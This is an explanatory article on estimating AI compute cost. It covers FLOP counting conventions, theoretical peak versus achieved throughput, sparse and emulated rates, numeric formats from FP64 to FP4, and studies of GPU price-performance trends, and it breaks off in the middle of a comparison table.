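# Peak and achieved FLOP/s, numeric precision and hardware utilization in estimates of AI compute cost

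## What a cost-per-computation figure is made of

The cost of computation is the money needed to carry out a given number of arithmetic operations. AI researchers usually express it as operations per dollar. They use such figures to estimate what an AI system cost to train, compare generations of chips, and forecast when a training run of an assumed size will become affordable. Manufacturers don't publish operations per dollar, so researchers have to calculate it from a speed, a period of use and a price, and there are several defensible choices for each.

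The V100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia released in 2017, illustrates how much cost-per-computation figures can vary. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 GPU Accelerator* (2017), the chip's datasheet, lists a speed of 120 trillion operations per second for one version, on the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. The reseller CDW charged $15,904 for that version in early 2018, according to The Next Platform's *Tesla GPU Accelerator Bang For The Buck, Kepler To Volta*. A buyer who could run it at full speed for three years would get about 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. A researcher could instead rent a V100 from Amazon, which began offering them in October 2017 (Amazon Web Services, *AWS Announces Availability of P3 Instances for Amazon EC2*, 2017), for $3.06 an hour (ServeTheHome, *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100*). If the researcher's program used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,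 for which Nvidia listed 15 trillion operations per second, and reached a third of that speed, the researcher would get about 6 × 10^15 operations per dollar, some 120 times fewer than the buyer.

Neither of them has made a mistake. Roughly a factor of eight comes from the kind of arithmetic, three from the unused speed, and five from the difference between buying a bare chip and renting a working computer.

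### Operations and rates

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate of doing it. OpenAI compared the two to kilowatt-hours and kilowatts in a chart caption that appears in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. Chip makers usually give figures in TFLOP/s, or 10^12 operations per second.

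Older sources write FLOPS for the rate and sometimes for the quantity too, so the reader has to tell from context which one applies. For example, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 estimate of how much computation went into well-known AI systems, uses "PF" in its worked calculations for the speed of a graphics card on one line and for the total work of a training run on the next.

OpenAI gave its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI rounded this to 10^20, and so does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI. The rounding adds about 16%, which is harmless in an order-of-magnitude estimate but can puzzle someone trying to make two calculations agree.

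The European Union's AI Act also defines a floating-point operation, because it places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The definition, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this includes copying a value, which chip makers don't count in the speeds they state. In practice the wording probably matters little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises counting matrix multiplications and ignoring the small remainder.

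A more troublesome ambiguity is how to count the operations in a matrix multiplication. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, and modern chips do both steps in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts this instruction as two operations. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix produces M × N entries, and each entry takes K multiply-adds, so the total is 2 × M × N × K FLOP. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that is two billion FLOP.

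OpenAI and Epoch AI both count a multiply-add as two operations, but Epoch AI warns that some profilers, the programs that measure what other software does, count it as one. Lennart Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute*, sees some justification for counting one, because a chip with a fused unit takes hardly longer to do both operations than to do one. Either convention works if it applies throughout. But if someone counts the work in multiply-adds and divides by a chip speed that Nvidia has stated in FLOP/s, the chip's utilization will appear to be half what it was. The label on a figure doesn't always show which convention was used. OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, lists a forward pass as "0.75 GFLOPS" and then doubles it, so "GFLOPS" here must mean billions of multiply-adds, not operations per second.

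### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits represent a number and how those bits are split between significant digits and exponent. FP64 (double precision) uses 64 bits and FP32 (single precision) uses 32. FP16 (half precision) and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 gives more of them to the exponent, so it covers a wider range of magnitudes with fewer significant digits. FP8 and FP4 use 8 and 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and take less time to move, so a chip can process more of them each second.

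How many more depends on the chip. For the version of the V100 in the example above, Nvidia's 2017 datasheet lists 7.5 TFLOP/s in FP64, 15 in FP32 and 120 on the tensor cores, which are separate units that do only matrix multiply-adds and, on the V100, take FP16 inputs. So "the speed of a V100" can mean any of three numbers, the largest sixteen times the smallest. Nvidia later revised these to 7.8, 15.7 and 125 for the same version in NVIDIA's *V100 DataSheet* (2019), though ServeTheHome was already using numbers close to these in October 2017. The revision, about 4%, is small compared with the differences between formats. For the H100, a later Nvidia chip, Erben and colleagues put the FP16 speed at close to 10^15 FLOP/s and note that FP8 typically doubles it.

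The count of operations, by contrast, usually ignores the format. OpenAI counted any addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of precision, and Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators do the same. An 8-bit multiplication then counts as much as a 64-bit one, although it costs far less to perform. The format affects a cost estimate through the speed, and an estimate that doesn't state the format omits one of its largest terms. In *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts complains of finding performance figures given as "FLOPS" with no explanation.

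### Peak and achieved rates

All the speeds so far are theoretical peaks. A chip's theoretical peak is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle, and manufacturers calculate it from the design. The achieved rate is the number of operations a real program performs divided by the seconds it takes. It is lower, mostly because arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and because not every calculation splits evenly across thousands of units. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* includes a similar caution about the peaks it quotes.

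Utilization is the achieved rate divided by the theoretical peak in a stated format. The format must be stated because the peak depends on it. A program that runs at 30 TFLOP/s on a V100's tensor cores has a utilization of 25% against the tensor peak of 120, but 200% against the FP32 peak of 15. A result above 100% is clearly wrong, but with a slower program the same mistake could produce a believable number and go unnoticed.

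Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of hardware utilization in language model training. When utilization hasn't been measured, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. OpenAI's default in 2018 was 33%.

### The identity

These pieces fit together as follows:

**FLOP per dollar = (peak rate in a stated format × utilization × seconds of use) / total cost**

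A cost-per-computation figure depends on the number of operations the chip performs, which is the product of its peak FLOP/s, its utilization and its running time. Epoch AI and Erben et al. estimate the size of a training run by multiplying this product by the number of chips. The number of chips cancels out of a cost per operation if utilization stays the same, since twice as many chips do twice the work for twice the money. Heim cautions that ten processors of 10 TFLOP/s do not add up to 100 TFLOP/s, because they lose time communicating, and this loss belongs in the utilization term.

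Seconds of use are the seconds a chip spends running jobs during its working life or rental period. Three years contain about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, but a chip that is idle a third of the time has only 6.3 × 10^7 seconds of use. An estimator can account for idle time here or by lowering the utilization figure, but doing both counts it twice. Erben and colleagues' formula uses training hours and a peak rate per second, so anyone who applies it has to supply the missing factor of 3,600.

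Total cost is whatever the estimator includes over the same period, which may be the chip alone or the chip with its server, networking, electricity, building and staff. A rental price includes most of these plus the provider's profit. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (November 2017) counts only the recommended retail price of the graphics processor.

An example with invented numbers: a chip has a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s in FP16 and costs $10,000. Its share of a server, electricity and upkeep comes to another $10,000 over its life. It spends 5 × 10^7 seconds on jobs, about nineteen months, at 40% utilization. Then

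10^14 × 0.4 × 5 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

and dividing by $20,000 gives 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Someone who used the peak rate as it stands would get 2.5 × 10^17. Someone who also left out everything but the price of the chip would get 5 × 10^17, and would be describing the same machine doing the same work.

### Three quantities called "compute cost"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from three quantities that go by similar names. The table applies each to the invented chip.

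| Quantity | How to get it | For the invented chip |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar of hardware | Peak rate / purchase price | 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar |
| FLOP per dollar | The identity above | 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
| Dollars per training run | Size of the run / FLOP per dollar | $100,000 for a run of 10^22 FLOP |

FLOP/s per dollar of hardware is the easiest figure to find, since it takes only a datasheet and a price. It measures how much speed a dollar buys but does not account for how long the hardware lasts, so it cannot by itself give the price of any amount of work. AI Impacts published its 2017 estimate as the inverse, $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS (10^9 operations per second). It then spread the price over three years and arrived at $1.1 × 10^-7 to $1.1 × 10^-5 per GFLOPS-hour. Three years have 26,280 hours, so the correct range is $1.1 × 10^-6 to $1.1 × 10^-4, ten times as much.

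A figure in dollars per training run depends on every choice in the identity, and also on what is counted as part of the run. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tried to estimate the cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. At the rate Google charged the public for its own AI chips, the final training run would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of the public rate, which put the run at around $3 million. After including the preliminary experiments and considering what DeepMind had said about its hardware spending, he settled on roughly $10 million for the whole project.

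OpenAI had written earlier that year that the hardware behind the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortized cost, the part of the purchase price that one run uses up, was much lower. That is hard to reconcile with $10 million. Part of the gap is probably that Carey included experiments and began from a rental price, but the difference also shows that a figure for what a run cost conveys little without an explanation of who paid and what the money covered.

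### Who made the early estimates

Forecasters wanted these numbers because, if advanced AI needs some very large amount of computation, the price of computation helps indicate when anyone could afford to build it. AI Impacts began publishing estimates in 2015, when its *Trends in the cost of computing* found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter of a century. Its 2017 work on recent hardware found slower growth, tenfold every 10 to 16 years. In 2018, OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold every year. Within months, Carey had combined OpenAI's growth rate with AI Impacts' price trends to ask how long such growth could remain affordable, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines built a much more elaborate forecast around the price of computation. But AI Impacts had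 mostly used theoretical peak speeds in single precision, whereas OpenAI had estimated the operations that systems actually performed, in any format. AI Impacts thought peak speeds exceeded real ones by a roughly constant factor. If so, the mismatch doesn't affect growth rates, but it does affect estimates of how much computation a given budget buys.

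## Theoretical peak throughput: how it is calculated and what it leaves out

Nobody has to run a chip to find its theoretical peak. The figure is the product of three numbers from the design:

**peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × FLOP per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second**

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) quotes a worked case that someone posted on Nvidia's developer forum in 2014, for a data-centre processor called the K40. The K40 has 15 blocks of circuitry, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and each block has 64 units for double-precision arithmetic. Each unit can finish one fused multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 745 MHz, or 745 million cycles per second. So

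15 × 64 × 2 × 745 × 10^6 = 1.43 × 10^12 FLOP/s

which agrees with the 1.43 TFLOP/s that Nvidia stated for the chip.

The factor of 2 in this calculation applies only if the program has an addition to go with each multiplication, as matrix multiplication does. A program that only added numbers would get one operation per unit per cycle, so it couldn't exceed 0.72 TFLOP/s even with every unit busy the whole time.

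Tensor cores fit the same formula with a much larger middle term. The A100, which followed the V100, has 108 streaming multiprocessors with four tensor cores each. According to NVIDIA (2020), each tensor core does 256 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit inputs, at 1,410 MHz:

108 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 1,410 × 10^6 = 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s

or 312 TFLOP/s. Memory, the links between chips and the software appear nowhere in either calculation.

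### Clock speeds and multiply-adds

A processor's clock speed varies. The base clock is roughly the speed the maker expects it to hold under sustained load, and the boost clock is a higher speed it reaches when power and temperature allow. Nvidia calculates the A100's peaks at the boost clock. If a heavy job limited an A100 to 1,200 MHz, its peak would fall from 312 to 265 TFLOP/s. A program that achieved 156 TFLOP/s would then have a utilization of 50% against the published peak and 59% against the reduced one.

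The clock speed probably also explains why Nvidia later raised the V100's peak figures. The chip has 80 streaming multiprocessors, each of which can do 1,024 tensor-core FLOP per cycle, so the original peak of 120 TFLOP/s implies a clock of about 1,465 MHz. The later figure of 125 TFLOP/s implies about 1,526 MHz, close to Nvidia's listed boost clock of 1,530 MHz. The FP32 and FP64 peaks rose in about the same proportion, as they would if Nvidia had rated the same design at a faster clock.

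Even the boost clock can be ambiguous. The version of the H100 (the A100's successor) that plugs into a standard PCIe slot has a specified maximum boost clock of 1,755 MHz, but Nvidia sets a lower maximum of 1,620 MHz for tensor-core work. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a contributor worked backwards from the published peak of 756 TFLOP/s. The chip has 114 streaming multiprocessors, each performing 4,096 FLOP per cycle, so that peak requires 1,620 MHz. Using 1,755 MHz instead would give 820 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

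Counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two halves the calculated peak. NVIDIA describes each of the A100's streaming multiprocessors as doing 64 double-precision multiply-adds per cycle on its tensor cores, "or 128 FP64 operations/clock". The formula gives the correct peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s with 128, but 9.7 TFLOP/s with 64. Because 9.7 is also NVIDIA's published FP64 peak for the chip without tensor cores, someone who checked the wrong result against the specifications could miss the mistake.

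AI Impacts tracked prices for "half-precision FLOPS" and, separately, "half-precision fused multiply-add FLOPS", a category it introduced to include tensor cores. Nvidia also assumes multiply-adds in its ordinary peak figures, as the K40 calculation shows, even though the names suggest that only the second category includes them. The large difference between the categories comes from the tensor cores.

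### Sparse and emulated rates

Since the A100, Nvidia has published a second set of peaks that assume structured sparsity. A matrix has the required structure if at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero. The tensor cores can skip those zeros and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, and calls the result "effective" TFLOPS. The A100's sparse peak is therefore 624 TFLOP/s, of which the chip performs only 312.

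Sparsity may well speed up a network that has already been trained. NVIDIA's method is to train the network normally, set weights to zero in the required pattern, and then fine-tune the remaining weights, with almost no loss of accuracy. But this does not speed up the original training run, and in 2020 NVIDIA described sparse training without loss of accuracy as an active research area. An estimate of training cost should therefore normally start from the dense peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) uses dense figures throughout.

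| Chip and number format | Dense peak, TFLOP/s | Sparse peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A100, FP16 | 312 | 624 |
| H100 SXM, FP16, preliminary | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| H100 SXM, FP16, current | 989 | 1,979 |
| H100 NVL, FP16, current | 835 | 1,671 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 50,000 |

All of these figures come from NVIDIA's own documents, but extracting them takes some care. The A100 datasheet prints the dense and sparse figures side by side. The H100 product page gives only the sparse figure, marked with an asterisk, and the reader has to halve it. The number 989 is on that page, but as the sparse rate for TF32, a slower format. The preliminary row comes from an early white paper in which NVIDIA warned that the shipping product might differ. The figure for the SXM version, which goes into large servers, changed by about 1%. The figure for the PCIe version fell from 800 dense TFLOP/s to 756, a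 cut of more than 5%. "The peak of an H100" in dense FP16 could therefore mean 756, 835, 989 or 1,000 TFLOP/s, depending on the version and the date of the document.

Halving the sparse peak to get the dense peak doesn't work for Rubin, the data-centre chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2026. In its 4-bit format, NVFP4, Nvidia rates the chip at 50 PFLOP/s for inference (running a trained model) and 35 for training. Footnotes identify the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense. The ratio is 1.43, so halving the sparse figure would give 25, well below the dense peak. Operators can turn on the sparse mode with a flag in the inference software, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

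It is easy to compare a sparse figure for one chip with a dense figure for another. NVIDIA's Rubin datasheet has a chart in which the company projects that Rubin will produce ten times as much inference output per megawatt as the previous generation. NVIDIA discloses in the small print that the Rubin system runs sparse and the older one dense. The comparison may be fair for a buyer who will use the sparse mode, but some of the improvement presumably comes from skipping zeros.

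The same datasheet lists Rubin's FP64 peak as 33 TFLOP/s, but its peak for FP64 matrix multiplication as 200 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA explains in a footnote that the tensor cores reach the higher rate by emulation, combining lower-precision calculations into a double-precision result. The 200 TFLOP/s figure therefore measures the double-precision operations the user wanted, not the larger number of lower-precision operations the chip performs.

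### LINPACK and DGEMM

Benchmarks, which are standard programs run to measure speed, typically give a figure between the calculated peak and the speed of useful work. One example is DGEMM, a routine that multiplies two matrices in double precision. For two n × n matrices, it takes 2n^3 operations but handles only 3n^2 numbers, counting two inputs and one output. With n = 10,000, that is nearly 7,000 operations per number, so the processor can do more arithmetic for each fetch from memory than it can in most real programs.

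LINPACK solves n linear equations in n unknowns, also in double precision. This takes about (2/3)n^3 operations, and the score is that count divided by the run time. Most of the work is DGEMM, so the two benchmarks give similar rates. AI Impacts cites a presentation in which LINPACK ran at 89% of the DGEMM rate in one test and 95% in another.

The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest publicly known supercomputers twice a year, uses a version called High Performance LINPACK and prints the result beside the theoretical peak. It also reports HPCG, a benchmark that solves equations whose matrices are mostly zeros, so that each number fetched from memory takes part in only a few operations. These figures come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), for the June list:

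| System | Peak, PFLOP/s | LINPACK, PFLOP/s | LINPACK / peak | HPCG / peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 0.6% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 0.3% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 82% | 3.0% |

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has the highest peak in the table but ranks below LineShine, in Shenzhen, on LINPACK. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in November with an unchanged LINPACK score. LINPACK itself reaches a higher share of peak than most scientific computing does. Epoch AI cites 5% to 20% of peak for common supercomputer workloads and 20% to 70% for training neural networks.

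LINPACK scores don't predict training throughput well, mainly because LINPACK exercises the wrong part of the chip. It requires 64-bit accuracy, whereas large training runs do most of their arithmetic in shorter formats on tensor cores or similar units. TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a variant that does much of the work in lower precision and then corrects the answer. LineShine drops to fourth on HPL-MxP, which TOP500 attributes to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from Nvidia B200 chips, ranks 21st on LINPACK but seventh on HPL-MxP, which it runs 24 times as fast as LINPACK.

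Memory and networking that are fast enough for LINPACK may also be too slow for training. Eagle, a Microsoft system built from H100s, reaches 66% of its FP64 peak on LINPACK. But the SXM version of the H100 has a dense FP16 peak about 15 times its FP64 tensor peak of 67 TFLOP/s. FP16 numbers are a quarter as long, so if each number is used in equally many operations, keeping the FP16 units busy requires nearly four times as many bytes per second. HPL-MxP is closer to training because it uses lower-precision units, but it still solves one very large system of equations, while training mixes matrix multiplications of many sizes with other steps and constant communication between chips.

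### Why estimators used peak anyway

For its 2017 price estimates, AI Impacts looked for speeds measured with LINPACK or DGEMM, but often found only theoretical maximums, which it thought ranged from "somewhat optimistic" to ten times too high. In its 2020 work, it quotes Grigory Sapunov, who had written a guide to deep-learning hardware and knew of no real task that had sped up as much as the V100's tensor peak implied.

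The measured figures were not obviously better, however. Different versions of Geekbench, a popular benchmark suite, gave results that differed by a factor of five. AI Impacts found scores from 46 to 199 GFLOP/s on one type of machine rented out by Amazon, depending on the task. A measured speed means little without the program, its version and its settings, and two research groups are unlikely to have used the same ones. Although a theoretical peak may be too high, it has the advantage that anyone can recalculate it.

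Peak figures also exist for practically every chip and can usually be matched to a date and often to a price, which matters a lot for studying trends. For its 2020 study, AI Impacts took peaks from TechPowerUp, a hardware database, and combined them with 38,138 price observations covering 352 graphics processors. To use training speeds instead, it would have needed comparable measurements on all 352, many of which were gaming cards. Epoch AI assembled peaks for 47 machine-learning chips and 1,948 other graphics processors, and defended them as an upper bound and a standard basis for comparison.

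I think the defence is reasonable for comparing chips of about the same age and design. Over longer periods it depends on AI Impacts' assumption that the gap between peak and real speeds stays roughly constant, which is open to some doubt. Epoch AI found that peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, while the rate at which chips can read their memory doubled only about every four. Over a decade, the first grows twentyfold and the second five- or sixfold. Unless programmers find ways to do more arithmetic per number fetched, chips will tend to achieve a smaller share of their peak, and a trend in peak FLOP/s per dollar will overstate the improvement. Shorter number formats partly offset this.

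## Numeric precision: which operations are counted

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between the exponent and the fraction, which holds the significant digits. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the formats in this table. The last two columns follow from how each format splits its bits.

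| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 covers the same range as FP32, but it can't represent any number between 1 and 1.0078. FP16 has spacing eight times finer near 1, but it overflows above 65,504. TF32 exists only inside Nvidia's tensor cores, which accept FP32 inputs and drop 13 bits of the fraction before multiplying.

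FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, chips attach a shared scale factor to each small block of numbers. Nvidia's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the company's version, NVFP4. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number, and the whole matrix shares a further 32-bit one. If the largest number in a block is 12, a scale factor of 2 lets the entries be 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±12. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors, so it fits the numbers less closely.

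### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

In schoolbook multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so a circuit that multiplies two n-bit fractions needs about n² one-bit multipliers. Including the leading 1, which the formats don't store, FP32 has 24 bits to multiply, BF16 has 8 and FP4 has 2, so they need about 576, 64 and 4 one-bit multipliers respectively. Smaller circuits take less area and use less energy per multiplication. Memory can also deliver more numbers per second at lower precision. The H100's 3.3 terabytes a second is about 0.8 trillion FP32 numbers or 3.3 trillion FP8 numbers.

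These squares overstate the saving for a whole chip, because registers and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and the running totals usually stay at 32 bits. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that halving the bits usually doubles the speed of a tensor core. One exception is the B300, a 2025 chip whose FP4 rate is 3.1 times its FP8 rate.

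Tensor cores brought a separate gain. The first ones, in the V100, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices in a single clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-adds. An ordinary arithmetic unit would have to fetch two numbers for each multiply-add, 128 in all. The tensor core reads the 32 entries of the two matrices once and uses each of them four times, and it needs far fewer instructions. Dongarra and colleagues list the FP16 peak of four generations of chips with and without tensor cores, so the effect is visible with the format held fixed:

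| Chip | Ordinary units, TFLOP/s | Tensor cores, TFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 31.4 | 125 | 4 |
| A100 | 78 | 312 | 4 |
| H200 | 134 | 989 | 7 |
| B200 | 80 | 2,250 | 28 |

"Half precision" on a B200 can therefore mean two speeds that differ by a factor of 28.

In a 2023 study of 47 machine-learning chips, Epoch AI compared each chip's tensor-core rates with its ordinary FP32 rate. On average, TF32 was about 5 times as fast as ordinary FP32, FP16 8 times, 8-bit integers 13 times and 4-bit integers 18 times. On the H100, TF32 was about 7 times as fast, FP16 15 times and 8-bit integers 30 times. Epoch AI equates the average gains with three to nine years of normal FP32 progress, but at its own doubling time of 2.3 years, a 5-fold gain takes more than five years and an 18-fold gain nearly ten.

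The choice of format can also change which chip looks cheapest per operation. In the same study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most FP32 operations per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar using 4-bit integers.

### Mixed-precision training

Developers who train a model in a short format use it for the large matrix multiplications and keep a longer format for the steps that rounding would damage, a method called mixed-precision training. Most of the computation is in the model's linear layers, each of which needs three matrix multiplications per training step. The first multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights, the numbers the model learns. The other two calculate gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if the inputs or the weights changed slightly.

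In 16-bit training, all three multiplications take FP16 or BF16 inputs, and the tensor cores add up the products in FP32. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, keeps its own copy of them in FP32 because the adjustments are tiny. For example, if a weight is 1 and each step adds 0.001, the result in BF16 would round back to 1 every time, because the next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078. In FP32 the small additions accumulate.

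With 8 bits, developers have to choose between more digits and more range. Dongarra and colleagues explain that weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) need more digits, which favours E4M3, while gradients need more range, which favours E5M2. A scale factor for each block can supply the range that E4M3 lacks. NVIDIA used E4M3 throughout for the FP8 model in its NVFP4 experiments.

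A "4-bit" training run contains a good deal of longer arithmetic. For the 12-billion-parameter model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA divided the work like this:

| Format | What it was used for |
|---|---|
| FP4 | inputs to the matrix multiplications in 84% of the linear layers |
| BF16 | the other 16% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network |
| BF16 or FP32 | attention, normalization, embeddings and the output layer |
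| FP32 | the optimizer's weights, the accumulated weight gradients and the optimizer's other stored values |

Running some operations in BF16 reduces the cost savings from FP4. Nvidia rates FP4 at four times the BF16 speed on its GB200 chips. If 16% of the operations run in BF16 and the rest run four times as fast, the job takes 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the original time, a speedup of 2.7 rather than 4. On the GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, the speedup rises only to 3.3. Both speedups assume that operations are split between the two formats in the same proportion as the layers. They also leave out attention, which would lower them further.

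### Three price trends from one market

Asya Bergal's March 2020 study for AI Impacts shows how much the choice of operation can affect a price trend. Bergal divided the price of graphics processors (GPUs) by their theoretical peak speed in single precision, in half precision, and in half-precision multiply-adds, the category that includes tensor cores. She left out running costs and cloud rental.

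She used two kinds of price, both adjusted for inflation. Release prices are what manufacturers recommended at launch. She gathered these from Wikipedia and other lists and followed the cheapest hardware over time. Active prices are what shops and resellers charged later, as recorded by PassMark, a benchmarking site. To exclude brief bargains, she removed the cheapest 5% of the active-price data in each ten-day period (30-day for half precision, where she had less data). She then fitted an exponential trend to the cheapest hardware that remained.

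| Operations | Years for a tenfold fall, release prices | Years for a tenfold fall, active prices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 (16.3–18.1) |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 (8.8–11) |
| Half-precision multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 (4–5.2) |

The single-precision data start in 2007 for release prices and 2011 for active prices. The half-precision data start in 2014 and 2015, respectively. Bergal preferred active prices because they should be closer to what people paid, and her headline rates are 17, 10 and roughly 5 years.

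The narrow intervals probably make the active-price trends look more certain than they are. Nearly all the prices came from one site, which seemed to collect them only from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and the data didn't include how many cards were for sale at each price. A larger dataset gave about 12 years for a tenfold fall at single precision, instead of 17, but Bergal distrusted it with reason, since it listed one card for sale two years before its release. She also checked whether the 2017 price jump, which she attributed to cryptocurrency miners, had distorted the trend. It had not done so for single precision, since the data up to 2016 gave 16 years. For half precision, she reports a fall of 14% a year over 2015 and 2016 and equates this to a tenfold fall in eight years, but at that rate it would take about fifteen.

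### Was half precision catching up?

Bergal suspected that the faster trends came from chip makers starting to give more of each chip to half-precision arithmetic, so that its price was "catching up", rather than from faster technological progress. Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, had told her that chip space given to one kind of arithmetic leaves less for the others.

Her numbers fit this explanation well. The active-price trends imply that a dollar bought 2 times as much single-precision speed in 2020 as in 2015, 3.2 times as much half-precision speed and 13 times as much multiply-add speed. The first two differ by a factor of 1.6. Nvidia added FP16 hardware to its chips in 2016, and a chip with full support runs FP16 at twice its FP32 rate, so one such step is enough to explain the difference.

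The multiply-add trend exceeds the half-precision trend by a factor of about 4. The multiply-add series includes all the half-precision data and adds tensor-core rates once chips with tensor cores appear. Bergal estimated that some of these chips were about three times better value than anything before them. A trend line fitted through a sudden mid-period jump tends to exaggerate the jump, so a threefold gain could appear five- or sixfold. Two one-off gains on top of the slow single-precision trend would therefore produce roughly the rates she found.

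It is less clear that these gains came from reassigned space. Up to the H200, Nvidia's ordinary FP16 and FP64 rates kept rising alongside the tensor-core rates, so the tensor cores may mostly have used space that newer manufacturing made available. Better design, such as reading each number once and using it several times, also contributed. Outright reassignment is easier to see from the H200 to the B200, when the ordinary FP16 rate fell from 134 to 80 TFLOP/s and the FP64 tensor rate from 67 to 40, while the FP16 tensor rate more than doubled.

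The catching up also lasted longer than a five-year study could show. Between the V100 in 2017 and the B200 in 2024, the FP16 tensor rate rose 18-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Some of that increase came from putting two dies (pieces of silicon) in one B200, and the price of a chip rose too. But growth in half-precision speed did not fall back to the single-precision trend soon after 2020.

### Later estimates

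Epoch AI fitted trends to the release prices of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 91 GPUs with FP16 figures, the doubling time was 2.30 years (1.69 to 3.62). It concluded that the two formats had probably improved at similar rates, and it criticised Bergal's multiply-add trend for relying on nine data points.

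The criticism is fair, but Epoch AI's FP16 result doesn't rule out that half precision was catching up. Its interval corresponds to a tenfold improvement in 5.6 to 12 years, which includes Bergal's 10 years for ordinary half precision. Epoch AI also discarded the FP16 figures for 20 GPUs because they were about 60 times slower than FP32, which it thought was probably an error. Many of these figures may have been correct. Nvidia's 2016 gaming cards, where half precision had the most catching up to do, ran FP16 at 1/64 of their FP32 rate because the company had given them almost no FP16 hardware.

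For single precision, Epoch AI's trend implies a tenfold improvement in about 8 years, while Bergal's implies 17 years, because their methods differ. Bergal followed only the cheapest hardware, at the retail prices of the time, whereas Epoch AI fitted a line through every GPU at its launch price. When Epoch AI included only the best-value GPU of each month, its figure rose to nearly 10 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues take a different approach again. They study 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and use the tensor-core rate as soon as a chip has one, because tensor cores and ordinary units compete for the same space. This table compares the estimates, with Bergal's rates converted to doubling times:

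| Data | Format | Speed doubles every | Speed per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
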